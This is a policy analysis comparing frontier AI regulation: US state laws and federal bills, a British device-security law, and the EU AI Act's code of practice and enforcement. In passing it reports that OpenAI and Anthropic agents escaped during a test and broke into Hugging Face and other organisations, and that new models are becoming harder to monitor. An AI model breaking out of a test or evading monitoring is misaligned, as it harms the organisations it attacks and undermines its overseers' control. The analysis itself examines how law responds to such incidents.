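New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that, like California's, require published safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act also treats outside standards much as California's law does. Fryc notes that the Act requires developers to disclose how they "handle" incorporating such standards but doesn't name any. Constantin reported that the New York and Illinois laws have stronger requirements than SB 53. A developer covered by all three would have to meet the strictest version of each duty, so a stronger law in one state could affect its practice everywhere.

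The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in Congress in July 2026, would have gone much further. The table compares that version with California's two bills:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of safety rules | Safety protocols and shutdown capability before training | Ten subjects, with the developer choosing its own rules | Federal minimum requirements for each framework |
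| Outside audit | Every year | None required | Every year, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, mostly after death, injury or catastrophic harm | Includes any loss of control |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have given a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements. If they had included outside testing for biological weapons, developer B could not have avoided the test by leaving it out of its framework. An auditor with no financial interest in developer A would have checked each year whether A kept its promise. The Hugging Face hack would probably have been reportable, because the bill counted a loss of control as a critical incident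 even if nobody was hurt.

The bill also defined large developers partly by their spending. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have qualified, although it is too small for most of California's duties to apply. Daily penalties could have added up to $365 million for a breach lasting a year, about two days of Anthropic's revenue.

The largest developers would also have needed a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill called safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $100 billion disaster would pass if the chance of disaster were 1% and fail if it were 10%. Nobody can reliably measure that chance for a disaster that has never happened. A verifier could, however, have lost its licence if models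 it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Representative Lori Trahan's bill originally included a clause that would have barred states from imposing their own duties on these subjects. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. Trahan later revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reported that the new version would not override stronger state laws and would set no binding federal safety standards. Congress has not passed either version.

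### Whether to start with disclosure

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that legislators do not yet know which safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

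Cybersecurity offers some support for mandatory incident reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that if the US had required companies to report cyber incidents twenty years earlier, it would now know much more about which security controls work. That knowledge might have spared insurers and regulators years of guessing.

Disclosure helps only if developers must disclose the important facts and someone can check them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could spot missing risk tiers by reading OpenAI's published reports, but the reports alone would not show whether the tests they described were carried out.

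Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some people who worked on their report have since taken jobs connected to the law: one writer joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

Critics also worry that a law based on companies' own rules will entrench weak practices. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of developers' rules that "it's totally up to them to choose". A developer that makes only modest promises can now truthfully say it obeys the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks SB 1047 would have let California start setting up mandatory audits before the Hugging Face hack. He may be right, but nobody can test whether those audits would have prevented the hack.

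The first year only partly supports this worry. SB 53 did not stop New York and Illinois from passing their own laws, or Newsom from seeking stronger powers after the summer's incidents. The greater danger is that developers will gradually promise less, which the law allows. Federal or state minimum requirements would limit that, but legislators would have to decide which tests to require. It would be easier to widen California's definition of a reportable incident to include any serious loss of control, and doing so would give the state the evidence that supporters of disclosure want it to collect.

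## The European Union's code of practice and technical standards for AI

California lets each large developer write its own safety rules, then requires the developer to follow them. The European Union instead set general duties in its AI Act and left the details to a voluntary code and technical standards. A developer can ignore both, but must then convince the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that it meets the duties in some other way. A British law on household devices gives some idea of what legal force adds to a voluntary code.

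### From a British code to a device law

In 2018 the UK government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for internet-connected consumer devices, such as smart speakers and baby monitors. According to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a report for the UK's technology department, the standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The UK Parliament passed a law on device security in 2022, and its requirements took effect on 29 April 2024.

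The government had first hoped that manufacturers would act voluntarily. But more than 90% of 331 manufacturers reviewed in 2018 had no adequate programme for handling reports of security flaws, an official said in Computing's *Government plans new laws to mandate minimum security standards*. That was the year the code came out, so the figure shows only where manufacturers started. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, provide later figures. Each year they check the websites of popular device makers for a way to report a flaw:

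| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

Four years after the code, nearly three-quarters of these companies still lacked something that requires little more than a web page and someone to answer messages. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that most of the law's requirements were straightforward to meet.

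ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* notes that the law made only three of the 13 guidelines compulsory. Manufacturers must avoid easily guessed default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* states that a device counts as compliant if it meets the relevant parts of EN 303 645.

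Whether uptake sped up depends on the starting year. The share rose by about 3 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2023 and by about 8 points a year afterwards. But Panesar and colleagues greatly expanded their sample in 2023, which probably lowered that year's figure. Measured from 2022, the rise was 4.5 points a year, almost the same as before that year. The manufacturers also sell worldwide, and some may have been preparing for similar rules in Australia and the EU.

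There is more direct evidence that the British law had an effect. It requires manufacturers to say whom to contact with a report and when they will respond. The share of manufacturers doing both more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the law by name.

Shops also have duties under the law. In 2025, 86% of the popular brands sampled at UK retailers had a reporting policy, compared with 77% at retailers elsewhere in Europe and 78% in the US. The US figure was 45% in 2024. It may have risen because some global brands adopted one policy for every country, but the researchers also changed their sampling method.

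A policy on a website does not show that anyone reads the reports. Tefal's product manuals directed people to a reporting page that no longer loaded in 2025. Manufacturers' own accounts are also unreliable. In DSIT's survey, done just before the law took effect, 58% of 33 manufacturers said they provided a reporting contact for all their products. When the researchers checked public information for 70 companies, they found evidence of a reporting contact at only about a third.

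### A code and a standard under the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, so companies reading the code knew that binding duties would apply whether or not they signed it. In the UK, by contrast, the voluntary code came six years before the legal requirements.

The Act provides two ways for a company to show that it meets these duties:

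| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, after consulting nearly 1,000 participants | Committees of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request |
| What it covers so far | General-purpose AI models | High-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
| Legal effect | A company can rely on it to show compliance | The law presumes that a company following it complies |
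| Public access | Free | Usually for sale |

A company that follows the code does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, though the Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to meet the duties. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could one day replace the code, but the Commission's original request to the standards bodies covered only high-risk systems, so the code is the main document for frontier developers.

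### What the code requires of a developer

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

When a developer that has signed the code prepares a new model, it first needs a safety framework. The framework must divide each risk into tiers, defined as far as possible by what the model can do, and explain which safeguards each tier requires. The developer gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. SB 53 also requires a framework, but the European code names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological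 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The developer then works out how someone could use the model to cause harm, tests the relevant abilities, and compares the results with its tiers, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, for example by blocking dangerous requests or giving access only to trusted customers. It also has to protect the model weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff.

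Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could become a loophole if developers are picky, or a necessity if evaluators are scarce, as assessors were for CMMC. The AI Office has held a workshop on what would make an evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

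Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary. If something later goes seriously wrong, the developer must make a first report within a deadline that depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
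- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as under the AI RMF, but it has to set its limits in advance and defend them to a regulator that sees the test results. If Developer B in the California example, which promised outside testing only "where appropriate", signed the code, it would have to get outside testing unless an exception applied.

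### Who signed and who refused

By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

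The Act requires companies that do not sign the code to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A company's commitments under the code can also count in its favour when the Commission sets a fine.

In practice, the AI Office uses the code to judge even the companies that rejected it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen how the office deals with them. Meta's refusal to sign left it free to argue for different methods of compliance, but did not exempt it from the underlying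 duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, test models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

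For the largest developers, a penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be far more than California's maximum. For Anthropic, it would be about $2 billion, based on annualised revenue from the third quarter of 2026. An order to withdraw a model from the EU, a market of about 450 million people, could cost even more.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss a provider's practices with it. But the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, just three weeks after gaining the power to do so. More than 30 companies received them, including Chinese ones, according to a Reuters story published by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete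 or misleading answers, so a false claim of compliance carries its own risk, much as it does for US defence contractors.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received further requests about their models' break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. In November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has not announced a fine or ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

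The EU's requests to AI developers already go further than anything California has done under SB 53. A Californian official said the Hugging Face hack fell below the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

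OpenAI could still argue that the Act does not apply to the hack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption may put the testing outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers escaped models.

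Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disagrees, and told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire life. She has a reasonable case. The Act requires providers to secure their most advanced models, and a duty that began only at release would leave a model's most dangerous untested version unprotected. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents damaged a real company's security, although OpenAI had not planned to test them there.

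If the lawyers are right, a developer's promises in the code about models it has not released would be hard to enforce. Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, so the promises could be hard to enforce during the most dangerous period.

### A small enforcement office

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one for each company that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

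A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which has also set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These companies may notice problems that a regulator would miss, such as an unannounced change in a model's behaviour.

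In November, Pour Demain, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, saying that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. A model report gives officials much more to check than a blog post would, but someone needs the time and skill to repeat the tests.

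### Late standards and postponed duties

The harmonised standards have had more trouble. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed it, and did not put a first draft, on quality management, out for public consultation until October 2025. That month they shortened their usual procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

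The standards were delayed partly because the committees could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers management systems, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights from particular products. A bank could manage its AI in an orderly way and still use software that unfairly refuses loans. The drafters also had to agree on tests for qualities such as fairness and robustness, on which experts disagree.

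The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, before the standards would be ready even on the faster schedule, so companies would have had to comply without the guidance the standards were supposed to provide. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed delaying the duties to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready, according to Lawfare. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the adopted amendments moved most of the duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

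If the law's duties had begun only once the standards were finished, companies on the drafting committees would have had a reason to work slowly. A set date weakens that incentive, though companies can still hope for another postponement. The delay did not affect the frontier developers' duties, because those depended on the code, which a small group of experts had finished in about ten months.

### Whether signatories changed their practice

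Some developers' documents moved closer to the code after the developers signed it. Google agreed to sign in July 2025, and that September it added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers the same four risks as the code, including manipulation. OpenAI wrote that framework for California's law, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it because of the European code.

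xAI's timing is also suggestive. It published its overdue safety framework in August 2025, within weeks of signing the safety chapter. But it had also promised that framework in Seoul, so the code may only have hurried it along.

In February 2026, about seven months after it agreed to sign the code, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause training. The code did not prevent this because it lets developers decide which risks are acceptable, though Anthropic would have had to send the AI Office its new framework.

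Little evidence suggests that developers who signed the code's safety chapter are more careful than those who refused. xAI and Mistral both signed it but failed the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, while Meta refused and ranked above them. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, so comparing the two groups cannot show what the Act itself has achieved.

All of this concerns what companies publish. Evidence of changed tests or postponed releases would be in the model reports, which are confidential. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the Commission's questions about what they have changed could provide better evidence, although the companies would have had reason to make changes after the hacks anyway.

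### Objections to the code and the standards

Critics think AI companies had too much influence over the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that model providers got their own workshops with the experts writing the code, while most other participants had far less access. The experts did soften the text in places. Early drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the final version does not include it among its four named risks.

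The experts who drafted the code had good reason to talk to developers, who know best which tests are practical. The final code was still demanding enough that Meta rejected it and xAI accepted only part of it. Anyone could compare the successive drafts, which made concessions to industry easier to spot.

The standards committees are much less open. Their drafts are mostly unavailable to the public, and people usually have to buy the finished documents. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety standards, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. Free access to a finished standard helps companies and their critics check compliance, but it does not give consumer groups a vote on its requirements.

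Technology companies object that strict rules will lead developers to release models late in Europe, or not at all. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its new image-processing models in the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025. Both decisions came before the code, however, and the companies' main complaints were about privacy and competition law. The decisions show that developers will sometimes give up European sales for a while, but not that the code has caused them to.

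Withholding a model from the EU market also protects Europeans only partially. The Act's duties apply to models on that market, so a developer could avoid them by selling a dangerous model only elsewhere. Europeans would lose access to it, but hackers in other countries could still use it to attack European hospitals and companies.
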